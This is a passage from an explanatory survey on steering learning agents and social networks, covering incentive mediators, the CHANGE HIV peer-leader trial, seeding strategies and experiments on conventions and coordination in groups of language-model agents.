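The paper uses a version of the stag hunt. If both players hunt, they earn 5 each. If both gather food alone, they earn 2 each. When only one hunts, the hunter earns 0 and the gatherer earns 4. If q is the chance that the other player hunts, hunting earns 5q on average and gathering earns 2 + 2q, so hunting is better only when q is above two thirds.

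At q = 0.5, the mediator must add more than 0.50 to the reward for hunting to make it the better choice. Once q rises above two thirds, both players prefer to hunt without the extra reward, so the mediator can stop offering it.

The method assumes that the mediator knows the game, has a list of possible learning rules that includes the true one, and can see how likely each player is to choose each action. It also assumes that the players' next behaviour depends only on their present behaviour and the current rewards.

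The mediator can practise on simulations of every rule on the list. If some strategy works well enough for all of them, the method finds one that will bring the real players close to the goal, whichever of these rules they follow. No other strategy can lower the cost or improve the result under one rule without doing worse in some other respect. These guarantees apply to an exact solution, which is practical only when the list is short.

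One test shows the effect of guessing wrong about which of two rules the players follow, one that makes them learn slowly or one that makes them learn quickly. Success meant ending very close to the best outcome after 500 steps.

| Mediator's strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost with slow learners | Success with fast learners | Cost with fast learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
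| Assume fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Learn while steering | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The mediator nearly always failed when it wrongly assumed fast learners, but wrongly assuming slow learners only wasted money. Learning while steering avoided most of this waste, but it failed more often with slow learners. If the two learning rules are equally likely, learning while steering costs 8.3 on average and succeeds 93% of the time, while always assuming slow learners costs 9.4 and succeeds more than 99% of the time. A mediator that cares mainly about success might therefore prefer to assume slow learners.

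When the list of possible rules is long, the paper proposes exploring first and then steering as if the most likely rule were true. In its example, ten players may each be one of three types, which gives 59,049 combinations. Some types learn more slowly when payments are high, so they collect payments for longer. Small payments don't reveal these players, because they behave normally until the payment passes a threshold. A mediator that chose payments to expose the differences identified the players' types almost perfectly within 30 steps, while one that chose payments at random took more than 300.

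### Steering a very large population

Tracking every player becomes impractical in a large population. Widmer, Huang and He (2025), in *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty*, give the mediator less information. After each round, the mediator sees how common each action is in each situation across the population, along with the choices and approximate rewards of one randomly chosen member. It doesn't know in advance what the members want or how their actions lead from one situation to another.

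The method replaces the mediator's list of learning rules with the assumption that members respond sensibly to rewards. This means that over any long period, no member does much worse than they would have by sticking to the best single strategy. The method also treats members as interchangeable.

The mediator starts with an optimistic target for what the population could achieve and pays members to move towards it. If the target proves unrealistic, the mediator uses data from the attempt to set a better one. It changes targets rarely, so that members have time to settle.

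The average gap between the population's behaviour and the best outcome shrinks towards zero over time. For one common type of learner, halving the guaranteed maximum gap takes 16 times as many rounds, ignoring minor factors. The real gap may shrink faster.

The average payment also shrinks towards zero if members have no preferences of their own, but if they do, the payments may never stop. For example, if the desired action earns 3 and a more tempting one earns 5, the mediator has to add about 2 every round just to make the two equally attractive. Widmer and colleagues guarantee only that the average cost approaches that of this permanent subsidy, and they acknowledge that a cheaper method may exist.

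This matters for social dilemmas, where the temptation to defect remains. *Deep mechanism design* describes a planner that learned to reduce the expense by rewarding cooperation at first, then punishing defection once cooperators had become common and rewarding them all was costly. The mediators in these two papers can't do this because they can add rewards but not impose fines.

### Which assumptions would people break?

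The assumption that the true learning rule is on the list is probably the least realistic. Nobody has a complete list of the ways people learn, and a person may change their approach halfway through. If the true rule is missing, the mediator can become confident in the wrong one, and the guarantees no longer apply.

People also remember more than their present behaviour shows. Someone who was cheated ten rounds ago may refuse to cooperate even though the current rewards favour it. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* defends its assumption by citing evidence that people rely heavily on recent experience. Koster and colleagues provide some indirect support, as they found that a planner without memory did almost as well as one with memory, but their game was simple.

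The population method allows members to base their choices on their whole history, but it requires them to keep responding to rewards. Some people will ignore small payments, misunderstand them or resent them. Others may look ahead and hold out for more, as the slow learners in the ten-player example did.

Finally, members differ in ways that an average hides. A hub in a network affects far more people than someone at the edge. Observing one random member per round also reveals little about small subgroups. If 1% of members respond badly to the payments, the mediator will sample one of them only about once every 100 rounds.

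### Steering without a mediator

An agent that takes part in the game can influence how others learn without making extra payments, by choosing actions for their effect on another player's learning as well as for their immediate reward. This is called opponent shaping, even when the other player is a partner.

Take two players in the earlier donation game, where cooperating costs 5 cents and gives the other player 10. One of them, the learner, cooperates for ten rounds, defects for ten rounds, and then sticks with whichever earned more. What it learns depends on the other player:

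| What the other player does | Learner's earnings from cooperating | Learner's earnings from defecting | What the learner adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50 cents | 100 cents | Defecting |
| Always defects | −50 cents | 0 | Defecting |
| Cooperates first, then copies the learner's last choice | 50 cents | 10 cents | Cooperating |

Only the copying player teaches the learner to cooperate. A shaping agent would choose copying because the agent accounts for what the learner will do later. Kulkarni and Brunswicker's program was also a shaping agent, since its reward depended only on what the other players contributed.

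Shaping is harder when both sides are learning. *Deep mechanism design* compares this to two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side as they try to avoid each other. Some researchers have dealt with the problem by giving software agents access to one another's learning signals. People provide no such signals, so an agent among people has to estimate from their behavior how they learn.

The shaping agent can also use this technique to gain at the learner's expense. Suppose the agent cooperates only 60% of the time after the learner cooperates, and never after the learner defects. The learner earns about 1 cent a round from cooperating and roughly zero from defecting, so with enough practice it learns to cooperate. The shaping agent earns about 7 cents a round. Together they earn 8 cents instead of the 10 they would share if both always cooperated.

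## What can an agent do when it sees only part of the group?

An agent may know how people respond to one another without knowing who talks to whom. It can ask a few people about their contacts, choose actions that do fairly well whatever the unknown connections turn out to be, and adjust as it learns more. The best-documented attempt was a project to choose peer leaders for HIV prevention among homeless young people in Los Angeles. Its results were promising but inconclusive.

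Suppose a health programme can train only one person and hopes that what they learn will spread. Alma has five friends, who know only Alma and one another. Ben has three friends, one of whom may know twenty more people. If everyone passes the information on, training Alma reaches 6 people, including Alma. Training Ben reaches 24 people if his friend knows the other twenty and 4 if not.

The programme cannot tell the two networks apart, but Alma is the better choice in one and Ben in the other. A programme that counts friends would choose Alma, although Ben reaches more people on average if the chance that the links exist is above 10%.

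The choice also depends on how readily people pass news on. If each person has a one-in-ten chance of telling any given friend, Alma reaches about 1.7 people on average, while Ben reaches only 1.5 even if the twenty links exist.

### Choosing whom to tell first

In computer science, influence maximisation is the problem of choosing a limited number of people to inform first, called seeds, so that news reaches as many people as possible. In the usual model, each newly informed person has one chance to inform each neighbour and succeeds with probability p. The expected number of people informed is f(S, p), where S is the set of seeds.

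Finding the best set of people is impractical in a large network, but a simple method comes reasonably close. It first picks the person who adds the most to the total, then the person who adds the most given the first choice, and so on. According to *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020), this method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

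The method requires the whole network and the value of p, and the researchers had neither. They worked at drop-in centres, which offer homeless young people food, clothing and other help. Social workers often needed a week or more of interviews to map the friendships at one centre, and there was no data for estimating p. The researchers therefore built CHANGE, a system that works in three steps.

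### Asking a few people about their friends

First, social workers interview a random sample of people about their contacts, then one randomly chosen friend of each person. In the trial, these interviews covered about 20% of the participants.

The second half of the interviews relies on the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. In a group of five where one person is friends with the other four, and those four don't know one another, people have an average of 1.6 friends. A random friend of a random person in this group has 3.4 friends on average, because four times out of five that friend is the person with four friends.

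The random interviews cover different parts of the network, and the interviews with those people's friends tend to find well-connected people, who can reveal more links. People's answers also depend on trust. Young people were much more willing to name their contacts when researchers explained that a computer program would use the names to choose peer leaders.

### Choosing leaders without knowing how news spreads

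The second step is to choose leaders who do fairly well at every plausible rate of spread. For each value of p, CHANGE compares what a set of leaders would achieve with OPT(p), the best that any set could achieve at that rate. It then looks for the set whose worst ratio is highest:

choose S to maximise the minimum over p of f(S, p) / OPT(p)

Here is an example with two possible rates of spread:

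| | People reached if spread is weak | People reached if spread is strong | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 12 | 40 | |
| Set A | 12 (100%) | 20 (50%) | 50% |
| Set B | 9 (75%) | 32 (80%) | 75% |

The rule picks set B. If it maximised the smallest number of people reached, without dividing by the best possible result, it would pick set A, which reaches at least 12 people, against 9 for set B. That choice would in effect depend only on results under weak spread, when every set reaches fewer people.

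The max-min ratio does not account for how likely each rate is. Set A reaches more people on average if the chance of weak spread is above 80%, so an agent with good evidence about p should use that evidence. The designers of CHANGE had little such evidence and considered values of p from 0 to 1.

Even this calculation is too hard to solve exactly, so CHANGE uses an approximation that is guaranteed to reach only about 40% of the best achievable worst ratio. It seems to do much better in practice. *Thesis Proposal* (Wilder, 2018) reports that an earlier version found leaders who achieved about 90% of the maximum spread whatever the value of p.

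### When invited people do not come

The third step deals with absences. A young person might miss the training because they were arrested or couldn't afford the bus. CHANGE modeled each person invited as having a 50% chance of coming. The researchers trained about four people at a time, and after each session CHANGE chose whom to invite next based on who had come. If the person invited from one circle of friends was absent, it could choose someone else from that circle.

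An earlier system, HEALER, also used the training sessions to improve its map, because each new leader could say which of their uncertain friendships were real. This made planning much harder. *Influence Maximization for Social Good* (Yadav, 2019) describes a version with 2³⁰⁰ possible states and about 14 billion ways to choose six people from 150. HEALER made the problem manageable by dividing the network into parts and testing its choices on random guesses about which uncertain friendships were real.

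### The field trial

Wilder reports encouraging results from four small pilots, each with a different method of choosing leaders and its own group of 60–70 young people. When an algorithm chose the leaders, 70–80% of the other participants said they had received HIV information from a peer, compared with 27% when the researchers chose the people with the most friends. CHANGE did about as well as the other two algorithms, although it had friendship data from only 18% of the young people and the other algorithms had the whole network. Because each method was tested in only one group, other differences between the groups could explain the results.

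The full trial enrolled 713 people aged 16 to 24 at three drop-in centres between 2016 and 2018. Rice, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Peer-Led, Social Network Intervention, Augmented by Artificial Intelligence*, compared three arms:

- CHANGE chose the peer leaders (253 people)
- the researchers chose the people with the most friends, the standard method in public health (209 people)
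- there were no peer leaders (251 people)

Each arm ran once at each centre, with at least six months between runs so that most of the previous clients had left. This produced nine separate groups. The leaders had four hours of training and seven weeks of short check-ins, and encouraged their friends to use condoms and take HIV tests. About 66% of participants answered the survey after one month and 58% after three months.

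| What participants reported | Leaders chosen by | Start | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom in the past month | CHANGE | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| | Number of friends | 33% | 35% | 24% |
| | No leaders | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Vaginal sex without a condom in the past month | CHANGE | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| | Number of friends | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| | No leaders | 46% | 35% | 40% |
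| HIV test in the past six months | CHANGE | 74% | 82% | 75% |
| | Number of friends | 67% | 80% | 74% |
| | No leaders | 72% | 81% | 83% |

The researchers adjusted for differences between the arms and compared each kind of leader with having no leaders. The odds of anal sex without a condom were 31% lower with CHANGE (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.98). They were 20% lower with popular leaders, which was not statistically significant (0.80, 0.55 to 1.17). The results for vaginal sex were weaker, with odds ratios of 0.78 for CHANGE (0.57 to 1.04) and 0.88 for popular leaders (0.62 to 1.23).

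Neither kind of leader increased HIV testing compared with the arm without leaders, although testing was one of the programme's aims. Knowledge about HIV improved mainly among the leaders. But the effect of CHANGE on anal sex remained when the analysis accounted separately for changes among the leaders, which suggests that the leaders influenced other people.

The trial doesn't establish that CHANGE was substantially more effective than choosing popular leaders, although Wilder and colleagues concluded that it was. CHANGE had a significant effect and choosing popular leaders did not, but their odds ratios (0.69 and 0.80) are close and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The peer-reviewed report, *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV* (Rice, Wilder and colleagues, 2021), gives stronger statistical evidence that CHANGE reduced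 anal sex without a condom (P < 0.001), but that result doesn't directly compare CHANGE with choosing popular leaders.

The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that there was no sign of CHANGE doing worse than the popularity method, even though CHANGE used friendship data from about a fifth of the participants and the popularity method used a full survey. CHANGE's improvements also appeared mostly within a month, which matters because most clients leave a centre within about six months.

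The design has several other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole groups to each arm without randomizing. With only three groups per arm, one unusual group could change the result. The arms differed at the start in sex, sexual orientation and housing, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers measured. Dropout also differed between arms, and only about half of the popularity arm answered the final survey.

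All the outcomes were self-reported. Wilder and colleagues argue that any bias should affect every arm equally, but peer leaders who promote condoms may change both what their friends do and what they admit. The researchers also worded the condom questions differently for the first 54 people in the popularity arm.

### Why a simpler survey replaced a better theory

Before CHANGE, the team had designed a survey method called ARISEN with stronger mathematical guarantees. It started with random people and interviewed a friend of each, then a friend of that friend, and so on. It used the answers to estimate the size of each community and placed seeds in the largest ones. In networks made up of distinct communities, ARISEN needed to interview only a small share of the members.

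The interviewees were hard to find. If each one has a 70% chance of being available when the interviewer needs them, a chain of ten interviews goes to plan only about 3% of the time, compared with 49% for a chain of two. CHANGE never needs a chain longer than two. This meant losing some of the guarantees, but social workers could carry out the procedure.

Those guarantees also had limits. Wilder's proposal reports a proof that, without assumptions about a network's structure, any method can do arbitrarily badly unless it examines nearly all of the network. A method that uses a small sample therefore relies on the network having some helpful structure, such as communities or well-connected people whom others will name.

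### Why Facebook misled

In *Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters*, Yadav, Chan and colleagues (2016) planned to collect friendship data for HEALER from Facebook, which looked cheaper than interviews. They cited research that about 80% of homeless young people were active on the site. They expected the Facebook data to miss some real friendships and planned to estimate how likely each missing link was.

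Pilot studies found that some young people didn't use Facebook, and that many of those who did were not Facebook friends with the people they spent time with at the centre. Facebook can also include many links that hardly matter, since a person may have hundreds of online friends they barely know. An agent relying on this data would therefore have been studying a different network, not just the right one with a few links missing.

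Even when Facebook is the right network, missing data can affect some selection methods much more than others. In *Using Partially-Observed Facebook Networks to Develop a Peer-Based HIV Prevention Intervention*, Khanna, Goodreau and colleagues (2018) had the friend lists of 298 young Black men in Chicago but could not see which of the men's other friends, numbering more than 180,000, knew one another. They focused on the best-connected of these friends, used a statistical model to fill in the missing links 100 times, and checked whether the best leaders changed.

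One method favored people with well-connected friends. Some of the leaders it chose on the completed networks were from outside the study, and it had also chosen 79% of these on the incomplete network. The figure was only 35% for another method, which looked for a set of people who were jointly close to everyone else.

Khanna and colleagues cautiously preferred the more stable method, but it may not be the more accurate one. Their model assumed that people with many known friends also had many unknown ones, so its results tended to confirm that popular people were popular. If that assumption were wrong, the stable method could give consistently wrong results.

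### Would a few more random seeds do as well?

If mapping a network is expensive, it may be better to spend the money on more seeds, the people who are given the news first. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) argue in *Just a Few Seeds More* that careful targeting often adds little. They show that in a broad range of random networks, either a few extra seeds chosen at random spread news further than the best possible smaller set, or even the best set doesn't spread it far.

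A 2018 draft by Akbarpour and colleagues uses a star network to show how a few extra random seeds, the people told first, can do almost as well as the best choice of seed. In a star network, one central person knows everyone else, and in this example each person tells a given neighbour half the time. Seeding the centre informs about half the network. A single random seed informs about a quarter on average, because it has only a 50% chance of telling the centre. With six random seeds, the chance that at least one tells the centre is 98%, so they do almost as well as seeding the centre directly. Well-connected people are easy to reach because they have so many neighbours who can tell them.

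Simulations on real networks gave similar results. Among Chinese rice farmers, six random seeds did nearly as well as five central ones after two rounds of communication. The draft also cites an estimate that mapping the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take over eight months. That is almost $1,600 per village, which could pay for several extra seeds if training them is cheap.

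Yadav and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a star network. The central person can inform everyone else, but nobody can inform the centre. The agent knows none of the links and may choose one seed. With 100 people, a random seed reaches 1.99 people on average, while choosing the centre reaches all 100. Extra random seeds would help little, because the only way to reach the centre is to pick it.

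The case for choosing seeds at random is strongest when adding seeds takes little money or effort, one conversation is enough to inform someone, and there is plenty of time. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) also finds that network information is less valuable when there are already many seeds. At the drop-in centres, each leader needed hours of small-group training and received up to $200, and many young people would soon leave. These conditions strengthen the case for careful selection, but the trial had no arm with randomly chosen leaders, so it can't show whether a few more randomly chosen leaders would have done as well.

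Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, proposes that an agent sort people into broad categories, estimate how many others a typical seed from each category would reach, and pick seeds from the category with the highest estimate. This needs much less data than a full map, but so far Sadler has tested it only in simulations.

### Do nominated seeds work better?

Another easy approach is to ask people to nominate the seeds. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024), the largest recent field trial, supports this. It involved 24,702 people in 176 villages in Honduras, where some households received 22 months of education about the health of mothers and children. The researchers varied the share of households that took part from none to all, and chose them either at random or by picking a random contact of a random household.

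When the programme targeted nominated households, it needed fewer of them to reach a given level of adoption in the village. The advantage was greatest when the programme covered a small or medium share of households. Some effects reached the friends of participants' friends, and knowledge spread more easily than behaviour.

This is much stronger evidence than the HIV trial because whole villages were randomly assigned. However, only 18 of the 117 outcomes showed a significant spillover to households outside the programme. About six would do so by chance at the 5% threshold, so the spillovers are probably real but limited to certain outcomes.

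Wilder and colleagues cite mixed earlier evidence on nominated seeds. In a 2015 trial, nominated seeds did little or no better than random ones, but in *Using Gossips to Spread Information* they did significantly better. That study asked people to name good gossips, which may identify willing talkers as well as people with many friends.

Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018) applied improved statistical methods in *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks* and found no measurable benefit from nomination. They also point out that the large field experiments had given imprecise estimates, so nomination could still have a useful benefit. Given the later results from Honduras, nomination is a sensible default when a programme can reach only a minority of households and asking for names costs little.

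### When people need to hear it twice

This changes if people act only after hearing from several friends, which researchers call complex contagion. Suppose each of 100 farmers knows ten others. Two randomly chosen seeds share only about one contact, so if farmers pass on news only after hearing it from two people, it stops spreading almost immediately. A few more random seeds would not help much.

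In an experiment in 200 villages in Malawi, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021, *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*) trained two farmers per village in pit planting, a method that can increase maize yields. If one informed contact is enough for a farmer to learn the method, the best pair to train usually has one farmer at the centre of the network and one nearer the edge. If farmers need two informed contacts, both trained farmers should be central and share contacts. So even with a complete map of the network, which farmers are best to train depends on how people learn.

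Within three years, adoption rose from zero to about 11% in villages with two central seeds. It was about 3 percentage points lower where government advisers chose the farmers as usual, but the gap was statistically significant only in the second year. In 45% of the advisers' villages, only trained farmers adopted the method. Villages with two central seeds were 56% more likely to have someone other than the trained farmers adopt it.

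Farmers who knew both seeds were also more likely to adopt than those who knew only one, as complex contagion predicts. Beaman and colleagues acknowledge that central farmers might have succeeded for other reasons. They also tried using the distance between homes instead of a map of friendships, but this usually selected farmers who were not central. Distance, like Facebook, was therefore a poor guide to who talked to whom.

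A small trial among dialysis patients suggests the same. In *Unraveling the Hemodialysis Patient Network*, Gillespie, Gayner and colleagues (2026) taught some patients about kidney transplants. On some days of the week they chose patients whose contacts knew one another, and on other days patients who connected separate parts of the network. After nine months, patients in the first arm had advanced by an average of 0.92 steps towards a transplant, while those in the second had gone back by 0.44 (P = 0.04). But only 22 people completed the study, assignment was not random, and the map of friendships was two years old by the time the selection could have an effect. The result justifies a larger trial, but not yet a change in how clinics choose which patients to teach.

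### Which missing facts are worth finding out?

An agent can hedge against some missing facts and lose little. Suppose there is an even chance that Ben's friend knows the twenty extra people. Training Ben then reaches 14 people on average. An agent that first checked the links could train whichever of Ben and Alma would reach more people, but it would reach only one more on average, or 15. Ben is also the better choice by the max-min ratio, because he reaches at least two thirds of the best possible number, while Alma might reach only a quarter.

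Other missing facts reverse the best choice and leave no good compromise. For example, an agent might have two seeds to place in two tight-knit groups of 20 people, with no links between the groups. If hearing from one friend is enough, the agent should put one seed in each group and reach all 40 people. If everyone needs to hear from two friends, that plan reaches only the two seeds, and the agent should put both in the same group to reach 20. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent can reach at most 21 people on average without finding out which is true, and 30 if it finds out first.

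An experiment can sometimes show whether exposure to two friends has a different effect from exposure to one, before a programme chooses whom to target first. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) analysed a country-scale trial that randomly exposed people to either one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. A health programme could run a smaller test of the same kind.

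CHANGE could plan only for the possibilities in its model, much as the mediators in the previous section could plan only for the learning rules on their list. The model allowed for every rate of spread but always assumed that a single conversation could be enough to change a person's habits. This assumption favours choosing leaders from different circles of friends. If homeless young people change their habits only after hearing from several friends, leaders with more friends in common might have worked better.

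## What changes when the group consists of AI agents?

A steering agent can have more control over AI agents than over people, because whoever runs the group can often choose each member's information, instructions and whose messages it receives. Some broad lessons from human groups still apply: incentives affect behaviour, behaviour spreads between connected members, and a committed minority can change a convention. But the numbers measured in human groups do not apply to AI agents, and sometimes an effect reverses.

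The agents in this section are language models, programs trained to predict text. Each acts by responding to a prompt that contains its instructions, the history of the game and whatever the operator reveals about the other agents.

### Does it help to see what others do?

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari changed only which agents could see one another's past actions. In each group, ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, played for 20 rounds. Every agent saw its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round. The researchers then added observation links, each of which showed one agent another's past actions, up to a maximum of 90, where every agent saw every other.

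They used six games:

- **Discovery:** take a safe 10, or pay 8 to try an unknown option that always yields 24.
- **Sum guessing:** pick a number from 0 to 50, so that the group's numbers add up to a hidden total.
- **Stag hunt:** earn 12 by hunting hare, or 20 by hunting stag if all ten agents do the same.
- **Common pot:** pay in up to 20 tokens, each of which returns 0.5 to the payer and 5 to the group as a whole.
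- **Threshold pot:** pay into a project that yields nothing until it has received 800 tokens, then 400 a round for the group.
- **Crowded bar:** stay home and earn 1, or go out and earn 10 if at most six agents go, but lose 2 if more do.

Private and collective interests broadly agree in the first three games and conflict in the last three. The table shows each group's average total score, with later rounds counting slightly less. For sum guessing, it shows the total error, so lower is better.

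| Game | No links | All 90 links | Effect of full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1,823 | 2,031 | 11% better |
| Sum guessing | 8,640 | 5,665 | 34% better |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | No clear trend across link numbers |
| Common pot | 9,299 | 5,514 | 41% worse |
| Threshold pot | 3,628 | 2,793 | 23% worse |
| Crowded bar | 192 | 125 | 35% worse |

Judging by the common-pot scores, average contributions fell from about 13 tokens to about 6. Agents who saw low contributions tended to lower their own. In five of the games, agents moved towards the choices they observed, but in the bar game they moved away from them.

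Moving away from the crowd didn't help in the bar game, because the agents tended to do it at the same time. With full information, the group earned about 128, which is what it would have earned if everyone had stayed home every night. If each agent had decided by coin toss, the group would have earned about 510.

Ilami and Heydari also compared four ways of arranging 40 links. The arrangement mattered little in the first three games. In the other three, groups did worst in a "barbell", two tight clusters joined by a bridge. They earned 13–33% less than groups in the best arrangement, a network with hubs. Ilami and Heydari suggest that the agents in each cluster settled into their own bad habit. Models of human cooperation often predict that clusters help, because they can protect cooperators from defectors.

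A network in which every agent had the same number of links did almost as badly as the barbell in two of the three games, which weakens the case against the barbell. In all three games, even the hub network scored slightly below groups with no links. An operator should therefore first ask whether agents need to see one another's choices at all.

This evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers adjusted the payoffs in advance so that information could make a difference. A model that started out more generous might spread generosity instead. An operator should check what behavior the agents would copy before revealing more information.

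### Can physics predict where a group will end up?

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tried to predict how opinions would develop in groups of AI agents. They ran 9,600 groups, typically of 32 agents, using four fairly small models. For eight rounds, the agents exchanged messages about either a maths problem with two possible answers or a political statement. Each agent had its own persona, and each link between agents was either friendly or unfriendly.

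The researchers distinguished three states. In indifference, most agents have weak opinions. In polarisation, they have strong opinions but form two camps, and in consensus they have strong opinions on the same side. The average opinion can't distinguish indifference from polarisation. It is zero if half the agents are at +0.2 and half at −0.2, and also if half are at +1 and half at −1. The researchers therefore also measured conviction, the average of the squared opinions, which is 0.04 in the first case and 1 in the second.

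Their model comes from the physics of magnets, where neighbouring atoms tend to line up. It adds up the pressures on each agent:

h = own leaning + F × (friendly contacts for − against) + U × (unfriendly contacts for − against)

If the total pressure on the agent is h, the chance that it is in favour next round is 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ). A pressure of 0 gives a 50% chance, and a pressure of 2 gives 88%.

Groups usually began in indifference and moved towards consensus, partly because hostility was too weak to keep them split into two camps. The fitted values of F were between about 1 and 3, while those of U were between about −0.5 and 0.7. U was positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, so in those cases agents moved slightly towards the views of contacts labelled unfriendly.

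Consensus sometimes improved the groups' answers, but not always. Groups became more accurate on maths problems because agents with the correct answer had more influence, but three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements.

The model scored 75–86% when predicting an agent's next opinion on new questions. This score gives equal weight to agents who changed their minds and those who didn't, so always predicting no change would score 50%. When the model had to predict the whole discussion from only the opening opinions, it scored 61–77%. It did about as well on mixed groups of 64 agents running the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

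A steering agent needs the longer forecast, which is less impressive. A simpler rule, which assumes that agents drift towards the group's average opinion regardless of who their contacts are, scored 55–68%. On maths problems, it came within two points of the full model for two of the AI models, so knowing the network sometimes added very little.

Identical groups also often reached different outcomes when the researchers reran them, which limits how well any model can predict a single discussion. The model was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome would occur, with an average error of about 3 to 5 percentage points.

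A steering agent could use such a model to simulate many arrangements of links and choose the one that most often produces the desired outcome. Based on the fitted numbers, removing links would probably preserve disagreement better than telling agents to distrust one another. But El and colleagues did not test interventions, so the model's forecasts may not hold once an agent starts changing the group.

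### When do more capable agents do worse?

Agents that compete for a limited resource need to make different choices, and more sophisticated agents can find this harder. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, March 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for only some of them. The simplest agents tossed weighted coins. In the most sophisticated population, the agents used different language models, learned from their results, and formed groups with agents of similar tendencies.

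The sophisticated agents overloaded the resource more often than agents that tossed coins when it had room for fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it had room for more. The sophisticated agents typically split into two opposing blocs of three, with one agent in neither.

Suppose seven electric cars share some charging stations, and six of them form two blocs of three. In each round, one bloc tries to charge and the other stays away, while the seventh car may do either. Demand is therefore always three or four. The table compares this with cars that each decide independently whether to charge, with a probability set so that average demand equals the number of stations.

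| Charging stations | Overloads with independent coins | Overloads with opposing blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% of rounds | Every round |
| 5 | 36% of rounds | Never |

Two stations are never enough for a bloc, but four or more are always enough for a bloc and the loner, and their predictable demand becomes an advantage. Real behaviour didn't follow this pattern exactly, but the pattern explains why the effect reverses near half capacity.

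The title overstates what the experiment showed about intelligence. All the models were tiny by current standards, and Johnson programmed the mechanism that formed the groups. The population that did best under scarcity flipped coins rather than using a weaker language model. The result is better evidence for the value of independent choices than for the danger of capable models.

The claim that some agents profited while the system failed also needs qualifying, because most of their wins didn't involve using the resource. When the resource had room for only one agent, it overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet some agents "won" 84% of the time. This was possible because agents also scored a win for staying away during an overload.

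Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested larger commercial models. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31% if each agent had tossed a coin. The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that, in the large-model runs with four agents, 19 of the 20 agents belonged to a type that contributed to overloads in only about a fifth of rounds.

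Newer models may have less trouble making different choices from one another. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play single rounds without communicating, and told them they were playing copies of themselves. Many smaller models did well when they had to match but very badly when they had to differ. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well at both. The researchers tested these two only in pairs, because games between two teams of two or three agents each cost too much. In those team games, most of the smaller models usually did worse than the standard prediction for players who can't coordinate.

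Capable agents don't necessarily cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), GPT-5 mini handled its own tasks efficiently but responded only 45% of the time when others needed information, even though it lost nothing by helping.

An operator may not need to wait for better models if it gives each copy a different time slot or lets a random number generator make the final choice. These fixes are easier with software agents than with people, who may ignore a schedule they dislike.

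### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

AI agents can settle on a shared convention without anyone choosing it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested this, usually with groups of 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two random agents each picked a letter, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions but didn't know they belonged to a larger group. Each group still settled on a single letter.

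The choice of letter was often far from random. When the options were Q and M, agents showed no clear preference on their first turn, yet all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The bias appeared in how agents reacted to failure, so testing one agent without any history would have missed it. After two failed matches in which an agent had played M and then Q, it chose M next 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, it chose Q next only 45% of the time.

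The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter. The table shows how many were needed to convert the group, as a share of its original size.

| Model | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

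In a similar game with people, the tipping point was about 25%, but no single percentage applies to all these models. In the Llama 3.1 groups, use of the less favoured letter collapsed even without committed agents. The models aren't perfectly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents played in larger groups and remembered only three interactions.

Critics objected that the models might just be repeating patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective bias and the tipping points, which involve more than an agent repeating a word that has worked. The researchers had also found similar biases when they used random strings instead of letters. The bias matters to an operator even if it comes from the training data.

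In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (May 2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested nine models and found that an agent's choice depended on its own bias and its tendency to follow the majority. When conformity was strong and the bias weak, a temporary minority could push the group to the option it would not normally choose, and the group stayed with that option after the minority left. A minority of less than 10% was sometimes enough.

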